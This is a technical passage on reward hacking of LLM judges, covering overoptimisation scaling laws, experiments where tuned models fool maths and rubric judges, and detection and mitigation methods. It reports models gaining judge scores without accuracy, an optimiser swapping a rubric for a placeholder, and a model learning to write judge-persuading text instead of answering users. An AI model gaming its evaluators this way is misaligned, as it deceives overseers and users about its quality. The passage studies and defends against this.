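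$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the training judge and the method. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the best-of-n peak is at $d = 2$, and the whole gain is gone by $d = 4$, although the training judge's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

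"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the two constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to different kinds of error. Random noise in the training judge's scores means that part of the optimisation favours replies that scored well by chance, which lowers $\alpha$ but can't make quality fall. Quality falls because of $\beta$, which the paper links to replies unlike any in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the judge will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so true quality peaked later and higher.

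The size of the tuned model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' study as its closest forerunner, but notes that they found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the results. Their fitted constants come from reward models that all learned from one larger reward model, so they give little indication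 of how far a developer can safely optimise against a prompted judge today.

### How hard best-of-n pushes

For best-of-n, the KL follows from $n$ alone. Rank every reply the model might write by the judge's score, and let $u$ be the share of replies that score lower than the chosen one. For a single random reply, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of $n$ replies, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL is the average logarithm of that density:

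$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 for four samples, 1.84 for 16 and 4.55 for 256. The peak at $d = 2$ in the illustration above corresponds to a KL of 4, which takes about 148 samples to reach.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice and no two replies get the same score. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however many samples the model draws, while the formula's value grows without limit.

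Ties also limit the pressure in practice. If the shop's judge only passes or fails replies, best-of-n can't distinguish between those that pass. On a prompt where half of the replies are good, it returns a good one at most 75% of the time, as in the first round of the table. It can't reach the later rounds, whether better or worse.

Best-of-n also can't make any reply more than $n$ times as likely as before. If the model writes a particular false promise once in 1,000 replies, best-of-16 will return it at most 1.6% of the time, even if the judge scores it above everything else. With 1,000 samples, the figure is 63%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. In Gao and colleagues' runs, KL grew with roughly the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n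 to reach the same true score, so KL is useful for comparing runs of the same method but not for comparing different methods.

### One mistake and three ways to exploit it

Rewriting the prompt is another way to optimise against a judge, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose the judge overrates replies that apologise at length. Retraining can raise the score by making the model apologise more, best-of-n by picking the most apologetic sample, and an automated prompt search by adding the line "apologise fully".

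*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through an example with five possible outputs, whose true quality averages 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One judge overrates two rare, poor outputs. With best-of-n against that judge, true quality rises to 0.68 at eight samples, then falls to about 0.10 by 1,000 samples. With a mathematical stand-in for retraining, true quality peaks at 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. With a stand-in for prompt rewriting, which can shift the outputs in only one fixed way, it ends at 0.60.

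The limited method did not protect quality when a different judge overrated the most common output, which was worthless. Retraining and selection lowered quality from the start, and the prompt method reduced it to 0.04 while the judge's score reached 0.87. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a small error, because the error depends on whether the model has moved towards the judge's mistakes or away from them.

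Prompt rewriting has caused this problem in production. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that review contracts and code, describes an optimiser that rewrote a model's prompt so that the model's explanations used vocabulary that the judge was more likely to pass. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

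Another optimiser in the same report, meant to improve a judge's instructions, replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. Since a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric. An optimiser can exploit any flaw in the measurement, including flaws outside the judge.

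### A model trained on its own verdicts

On open-ended tasks, it is hard to tell how much of a rising score reflects better quality. With problems that have answer keys, researchers can measure true accuracy throughout training, as long as the judge never receives the key. Zhou (2026) did this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems.

In each round, Zhou had a Qwen 3 model write four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model judged whether each answer was correct, and Zhou trained it with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate for the 4-billion-parameter model on a test of 1,319 new questions had risen from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while the model's true accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. In runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy was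 still flat.

The model answered in a short format with its reasoning switched off. This deliberately kept its accuracy low, so that the judge would have many wrong answers it could accept.

An additional run showed that the judge's reward was responsible. Zhou kept the algorithm and the data the same but picked the preferred answers with the answer key. The judge's pass rate then kept pace with accuracy, which rose by three points. Under the judge's reward, the wrong answers had become more persuasive, but not more numerous or longer. The original 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 44% of its own model's wrong answers before training and 93% afterwards. Most of these were tidy solutions with an arithmetic mistake.

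### Accuracy limits the gap

The gap between the judge's pass rate $p$ and the model's accuracy $a$ follows from the earlier formula for the share of outputs that a judge accepts. Let FPR be the judge's false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. Subtracting $a$ from the accepted share gives

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

Before training, Zhou's model had an accuracy of 0.209, and the judge had a false positive rate of 0.651 and a false negative rate of 0.036. The judge's score therefore exceeded the model's accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 51 percentage points. After training, the gap was 74 points. More than two thirds of it was there before training because the judge was already poor.

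Since FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1 - a$. For Zhou's model the limit was 79 points, and training raised the gap most of the way to it. The furniture shop's best checkpoint gives 80% good replies, so its limit is 20 points. If the judge still rejects one good reply in ten, the largest possible gap is 12 points, with a pass rate of 92%.

The ceiling is reassuring only if accuracy holds steady. It did in Zhou's runs, but if training lowers accuracy, the ceiling rises.

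The formula fits the settings where Zhou's models were more accurate. When they could reason step by step, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and after training the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite popular misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the judge slightly understated its accuracy. But a small gap doesn't show that the judge is reliable. In one of the step-by-step runs, the judge ended up accepting 54% of the wrong answers, and the gap was small because there were few of them.

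Hacking isn't inevitable at low accuracy either. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, starting at 24% accuracy. The judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs with no change in accuracy, and in the other two the pass rate didn't rise.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

To test whether a different judge would catch these answers, Zhou had four other judges grade the 4-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after training. The table shows one of the three runs and includes Youden's J, which measures how well each judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

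| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | J, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B (the training judge) | 65%, 91% | 0.31, 0.06 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59%, 83% | 0.36, 0.10 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 57%, 77% | 0.38, 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76%, 92% | 0.21, 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48%, 57% | 0.27, 0.08 |
| Qwen 4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44%, 55% | 0.31, 0.09 |

Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although only one was used in training. Llama had the smallest rise in false-positive rate, but it also began to reject correct answers more often.

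Requiring judges from three model families to agree barely helped. The panel in the table accepted 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than Llama alone, and the average across the three runs was 65%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, that panel would have accepted 47%.

When the panel supplied the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen 3 14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

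Zhou's explanation is that a judge without an answer key mostly assesses how plausible an answer looks. If several judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, an answer with enough of those signs will pass any vote. Shared mistakes also made a panel ineffective in the study of capitals, where Yue and Vance trained models on the majority verdict of five equally strict judges. The models refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

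### Making the judge answer first

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first. Zhou initially told it to solve the problem itself and reject the candidate answer if unsure, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" and a number before comparing, and to accept only a match. The same judge, with the same candidate answer in its prompt, then accepted 1.2%. A Llama judge improved almost as much, to 3.5%.

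A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% on these problems. A judge that accepts 72% of wrong answers can't have solved the problems independently, whatever its instructions were. GPT-4 graded maths better in 2023 when it had solved the problems separately beforehand, which was a milder form of the same effect.

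Zhou also used the method as a reward, training the model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the false gain in score, but the model's accuracy still didn't rise.

Having the judge write its own solution first only helps if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks by choosing the best of 16 programs, with no training. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge's pass rate for the chosen programs was 59 points above their true pass rate. When the judge wrote its own solution first, the gap grew to 64 points because its solutions were mostly wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap shrank from 38 points to 23. The maths experiment was unusually favourable because the judge, with reasoning allowed, solved 93% of the problems, while the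 tuned model, answering without reasoning, got about 20% right. The method also needs an answer that a program can compare, which a reply about a cracked table doesn't have.

### Twelve pairings of models and judges

Zhou's model mostly judged its own outputs and was trained with DPO. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a separate judge and GRPO. Wang tuned the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, after first training them on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Eight judges from three developers, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, supplied the reward in 12 pairings. Each judge answered Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first, and Wang calculated the reward from the probabilities the judge gave to those two words.

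The table shows half of the pairings, measured on 200 problems kept out of training.

| Judge | Tuned model | Answers accepted, start and step 150 | True accuracy, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.5B | 69%, 90% | 61%, 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
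| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings, which is within the range of chance, and it collapsed with the weakest judges. The last row also shows that the ceiling on the gap can rise. It was 67 points at the start, but the gap had reached 98 by step 150.

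The mistakes look ordinary. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The tuned model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the answer a score of 0.82 out of 1.

Flat accuracy might only mean that the models were too small to learn more. To check, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward was the problem for that model. The smaller model gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, so its lack of progress under a judge is weak evidence against judges. The collapses are stronger evidence, because the smaller model's accuracy stayed close to 33% when it trained with the answer key.

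The models' answers during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case rising from 23% to 47% correct, so a developer watching these runs could easily have thought they were going well. Wang found that most of this rise came from the models becoming more consistent. Their random samples had begun to match the answer to which they already gave the highest probability, and that answer was right about as often as before. Training on true answers had the same effect in its early stages.

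### The judge's quality or its lead

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, take the view that how quickly a model learns to fool its judge depends on how far the judge is ahead of the model, rather than on how good the judge is in itself. They write that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

Wang designed the pairings to test whether a judge's lead over the model being trained matters more than its absolute ability. One comparison set a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion judge against a 1.5-billion model with a 7-billion judge. The first judge has the larger lead over its model, but the second is better in absolute terms. If the lead mattered most, the first judge's false-positive rate should have risen no faster than the second's. Instead, it rose halfway from its starting value to 100% after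 about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the second. Another comparison of this kind gave a result in the same direction.

Across the 12 pairings, better judges tended to be fooled less. Wang measured a judge's initial quality by how reliably it scored correct answers above wrong ones. Initial quality had a correlation of −0.69 with how far the judge was eventually fooled (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The judge's lead over the model had a correlation of −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34).

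The results lean towards the judge's quality rather than its lead over the tuned model, but they don't settle the question. The interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. A judge's lead is its quality minus a constant for each tuned model, and with only two such models, the two measures were nearly the same. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. It was fooled no sooner than the judge Wang compared it with, but that judge had already been fooled almost completely, so there was little room for a difference in how badly the two were fooled.

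Larger judges did better within each family, but size did not reliably predict quality across families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the false-positive rate rose 37% of the way to 100% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

Kenton and colleagues studied a judge weaker than the tuned model, a case Wang mostly couldn't study. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The tuned model started slightly below that, soon overtook the judge, and peaked at about 73%. Its accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the answer key instead reached 77%. Late in training, nearly every solution contained text that imitated the judge or a critic.

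When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the model learned to fool it faster. This could be because the judge was worse in absolute terms or because it was worse relative to the model. The model overtook the judge early in every run, so there is no run with a consistently stronger judge for comparison.

A cleaner test would keep one judge and vary only the tuned model. In Gao and colleagues' study, the tuned models differed fivefold in size, yet true quality peaked at almost the same KL, which suggests that the judge's lead over the tuned model matters little. Wang's two models gave mixed results. With one judge, the larger model began to gain score without gaining quality later than the smaller one did. With another judge, this happened sooner or at the same time, depending on the threshold.

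The studies also differ on whether a judge's reward can improve a model. Quality rose before it fell in Kenton and colleagues' and Gao and colleagues' runs, but it never clearly rose in Zhou's or Wang's. The judges in Zhou's and Wang's studies were much weaker, gave a verdict with little or no reasoning, and accepted many wrong answers from the start. The tuned models were small (at most 14 billion parameters in Zhou's study and 1.5 billion in Wang's), and most of the problems were grade-school maths. Neither result shows that a strong judge with time to reason would fail in the same way. The results also may not apply to customer-service replies, which can be partly good, whereas the answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

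Both views imply that a developer can train against a better judge for longer before its scores become unreliable. But if the judge's lead over the tuned model matters, a judge that was safe at the start of a project becomes less safe as the model improves, and the developer has to replace it with a stronger one. If only the judge's own quality matters, the developer can keep it. Until someone establishes which matters, a developer who keeps one judge through several rounds of training should measure its false-positive rate again on each new model's outputs.

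## Reward hacking of judges on open-ended tasks

In the maths experiments, an answer key showed when a judge's score no longer reflected quality. The furniture shop has no answer key for a reply about a cracked table. Unless it pays people to grade every checkpoint, its best substitute is a reference judge, a stronger judge or panel not used in training. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the reference judge's score stalls or falls, the tuned model has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

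### What diverging scores can show

The direction in which each judge's score moves is more informative than the size of the gap between the two scores, since one judge may simply be stricter. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout*, a constant bias can shift a judge's whole curve up or down, but it can't make that curve fall while the other judge's rises.

If a judge's error rates stay fixed, its pass rate is a linear function of the share of good replies, with Youden's J as the slope. The slope is positive for any judge that beats chance, so the pass rates of two such judges rise and fall together as the share of good replies changes. One may change faster than the other, so the gap between them can widen harmlessly while both rise. But if they move in opposite directions, the error rates of at least one judge must have changed.

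Comparing the two judges' pass rates doesn't show which judge changed. Suppose half of the shop's replies are good at first. The training judge, with its usual error rates, passes 60% of them, and a reference judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 passes 52.5%. After training, the training judge passes 68% and the reference judge passes 48%. Quality may have fallen to 45% while the training judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.3 to 0.5. But the pass rates would be the same if quality had risen to 63% and the reference judge's sensitivity had fallen to 0.70 because it had started rejecting good replies for their new layout. Only people reading a sample of replies could tell which had happened.

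The comparison can also miss hacking altogether. If the tuned model learns to fool both judges, both scores rise. If both judges apply the same rubric, neither score reflects faults that the rubric leaves out.

### A weak training judge and a strong one

To study rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

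Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,U_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $U_k$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If the shop's judge newly credits a reply with stating the 30-day limit (weight 3) and asking for a photo (weight 2), and the panel finds no request for a photo, the share is 2/5, or 40%.

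| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine and science | 83%, 76% | 92%, 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no trend |

Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. Under the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together.

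The rise from 39% to 65% may overstate the growth of hacking, because new credits include criteria whose verdicts flip by chance between checkpoints. These chance flips make up a larger share of new credits once real progress slows. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides more direct evidence that quality fell. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

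Larger tuned models didn't avoid the problem. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but with the weak judge in medicine, their share of bad credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, about as fast as in the 7-billion-parameter model. This fits the view that the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the tuned model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on replies from older GPT-4 models. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure, the strong training judge was as good as the panel, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. They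 also did only one training run for each combination of judge and domain.

### What fooled the judges

To find out why the training judges gave credit wrongly, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what caused each of 53,447 rejected credits and had a smaller model sort the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them. The shop's judge would make this mistake if it credited "states the 30-day limit and asks for a photo" to a reply that only asks for a photo. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply merely implied or left out. In the other 29%, the reply was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

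The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should therefore help with either judge, although the study didn't test this.

*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a similar error, in which a judge gives a high mark for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing. Deleting the relevant content from a reply and checking whether the judge still gives credit can catch this error. In GRPO, correcting one such mistake can change a reply's advantage from positive to negative.

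### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse replies if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel of three models medical replies from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

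The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. About 90% of their weight rewarded replies for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% covered errors and unwanted content. Under such a rubric, an extra sentence can earn credit but rarely loses any, even if it is false. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria they met on errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The replies also became 2.8 times as long.

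The panel's preference for the original model isn't conclusive, because the prompt without rubrics told the panel to score conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. Nobody asked people to compare the replies. The trained model had improved on HealthBench, though those rubrics also put 76% of their weight on content that should be present.

A stronger judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality as scored without rubrics fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

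Developers can counter reward hacking by adding rubric criteria with negative weights for padding, false claims and other known faults. They can also track the parts of a rubric separately, as *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) does, because the total score can rise even when the model is hacking some of them.

### A stopping signal without a reference judge

Asking three large models about every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the tuned model's own probabilities:

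1. At each checkpoint, the tuned model receives 300 test prompts with the rubric included, and writes ten replies to each.
2. The developer computes how probable the model finds each reply with the rubric in the prompt, and again with the rubric removed.
3. The signal is the average difference in log-probability per token (a word or part of a word):

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi(y|x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

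where $x$ is the prompt, $C$ the rubric, $y$ the reply and $|y|$ its length in tokens. The signal is normally negative, because a model is more likely to write such replies when it can see the rubric. If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of reply without seeing the rubric.

In all four main runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated that training under the weak judge should stop.

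Stopping at the right time made only a modest difference in these runs. Across the three sizes of tuned model, choosing a checkpoint by $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing by the training judge. $\Delta$ also can't be used to find gaps in the rubric, since it measures only how far the model has learned to follow the rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

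Yang and colleagues compared two judges' scores every 20 training steps, on questions outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, was the reference judge. When they trained Qwen 3 8B on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

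The reference judge appears to have been right, because late in training the replies were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science reply ran to the length limit.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. The reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met, computed over only the remaining criteria. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

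Dropping criteria makes the reward less dependable for a reply that relies on just one of them. Suppose each criterion has an even chance of being dropped. If one reply beats its group by four points on a single heavy criterion, its lead is either four points or nothing. If another beats the group by one point on each of four criteria, its lead is between one and three points seven times out of eight. But both leads average two points, so it isn't obvious why hundreds of training steps would favor the second reply. Yang and colleagues offer their account as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

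The table shows the average reference score between steps 400 and 600.

| Domain and model | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Some of these gains are probably due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained most configurations only once, but they ran the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the other scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. That three-point difference between identical runs is as large as any of the gains in medicine. The seven-point gain in science is larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

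Dropout mostly limits the damage from training too long. The best checkpoint of the 8B medical model scored 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with it. In science, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the dropout run's later average. A developer who can use a reference judge would therefore gain more by stopping near the peak than by adding dropout.

Many rubrics contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method. If a rubric includes the same requirement twice and each copy has an even chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. This raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of domain and model size, but the largest gain was measured against the weaker of the two 4B medical runs.

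*STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses an independent check to decide how much weight to give the training judge's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the method scored 0.317 with a separate evaluation judge, compared with 0.271 for ordinary GRPO.

### Planting a known bias

In all of these experiments, the researchers had to infer the judge's errors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted an error. One judge scored each reply against a rubric. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, blessings or self-praise, and gave the reply a bonus of 0.5 if it found that feature. The researchers could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

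They trained Qwen 3 4B with each of the four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the fixed format in the health task, probably because these features were too rare for training to reinforce.

Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus clearly raised the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring replies. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these two conditions and used the step that came up most often. The last two columns of the table show the difference, in points, between each model and one trained on the clean score alone. The task benchmark is IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health.

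| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | Task benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | −4.2 | +0.1 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | −6.0 | +1.0 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 | −6.0 | −1.5 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | −11.3 | −2.1 |
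| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | −9.6 | +2.0 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful reply has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, measured over the first 60 steps. Features with a ratio near 1 spread early, and those that were more common in unsuccessful replies took much longer. This may be because the clean reward initially works against features that tend to accompany bad replies. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the order was similar with larger and smaller bonuses.

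General benchmarks can miss the damage done by reward hacking. The self-praising instruction model lost nearly ten points on IFBench but gained two on Arena-Hard, where another judge compares replies.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searched the training logs for the start of hacking without seeing the clean score. Its best version detected hacking in all six runs and located the start with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed hacking in three runs. Real judges have many weaker biases, so hacking may be harder to find in practice.

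### Fooling the reference judge as well

In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, comparing the training and reference judges led to the wrong conclusion. Their reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored replies from 0 to 9, and they trained a series of Qwen 3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the Qwen judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers first trained some of the reasoning judges to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and trained the rest only on its scores.

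Each judge then supplied the reward for one or more small tuned models. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it penalises large score differences more than small ones. Here 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement | Tuned models' later scores from the reference judge |
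|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor, despite high training scores |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Poor, despite high training scores |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Poor, despite high training scores |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rising |

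The reference judge gave higher scores to models tuned with the 4B reasoning judge than to those tuned with the 14B judge with rubrics, even though a developer choosing between the two judges by agreement would pick the 14B one.

But the 4B judge's apparent success was a more serious failure, because Llama 3.1 8B, trained with this judge, had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that persuaded judges to approve. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading the replies, and all of the more than 100 they inspected used the same strategy. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to counter it, but this did not work.

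The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, which uses different prompts and had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of replies. The model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3. It had learned a similar strategy. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, which may have helped the strategy to carry over. (The next section covers related judges.)

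The reference score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then jumped. Such a jump is a good reason for someone to read the replies, even when every judge scores them highly.

### What a judge's accuracy predicts

Accuracy on a fixed test set is useful for ruling out bad judges but much less helpful for choosing between fairly good ones. Among the candidates that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 30B wrongly credited 37% of all medical criteria, which is too many for its scores to be used in training. The difference between 83% and 92% agreement also mattered a great deal in their runs.

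The main reason is that a test set contains ordinary replies. If the judge wrongly accepts a type of reply that makes up one in 1,000 of them, the error lowers its measured accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Training may still make that type the most common, as with the shop's false promises of a refund.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared judges on 1,248 human-reviewed citation decisions. Judges with similar F1 scores had quite different false-positive and false-negative rates, so training models on their verdicts would reinforce different behaviour.

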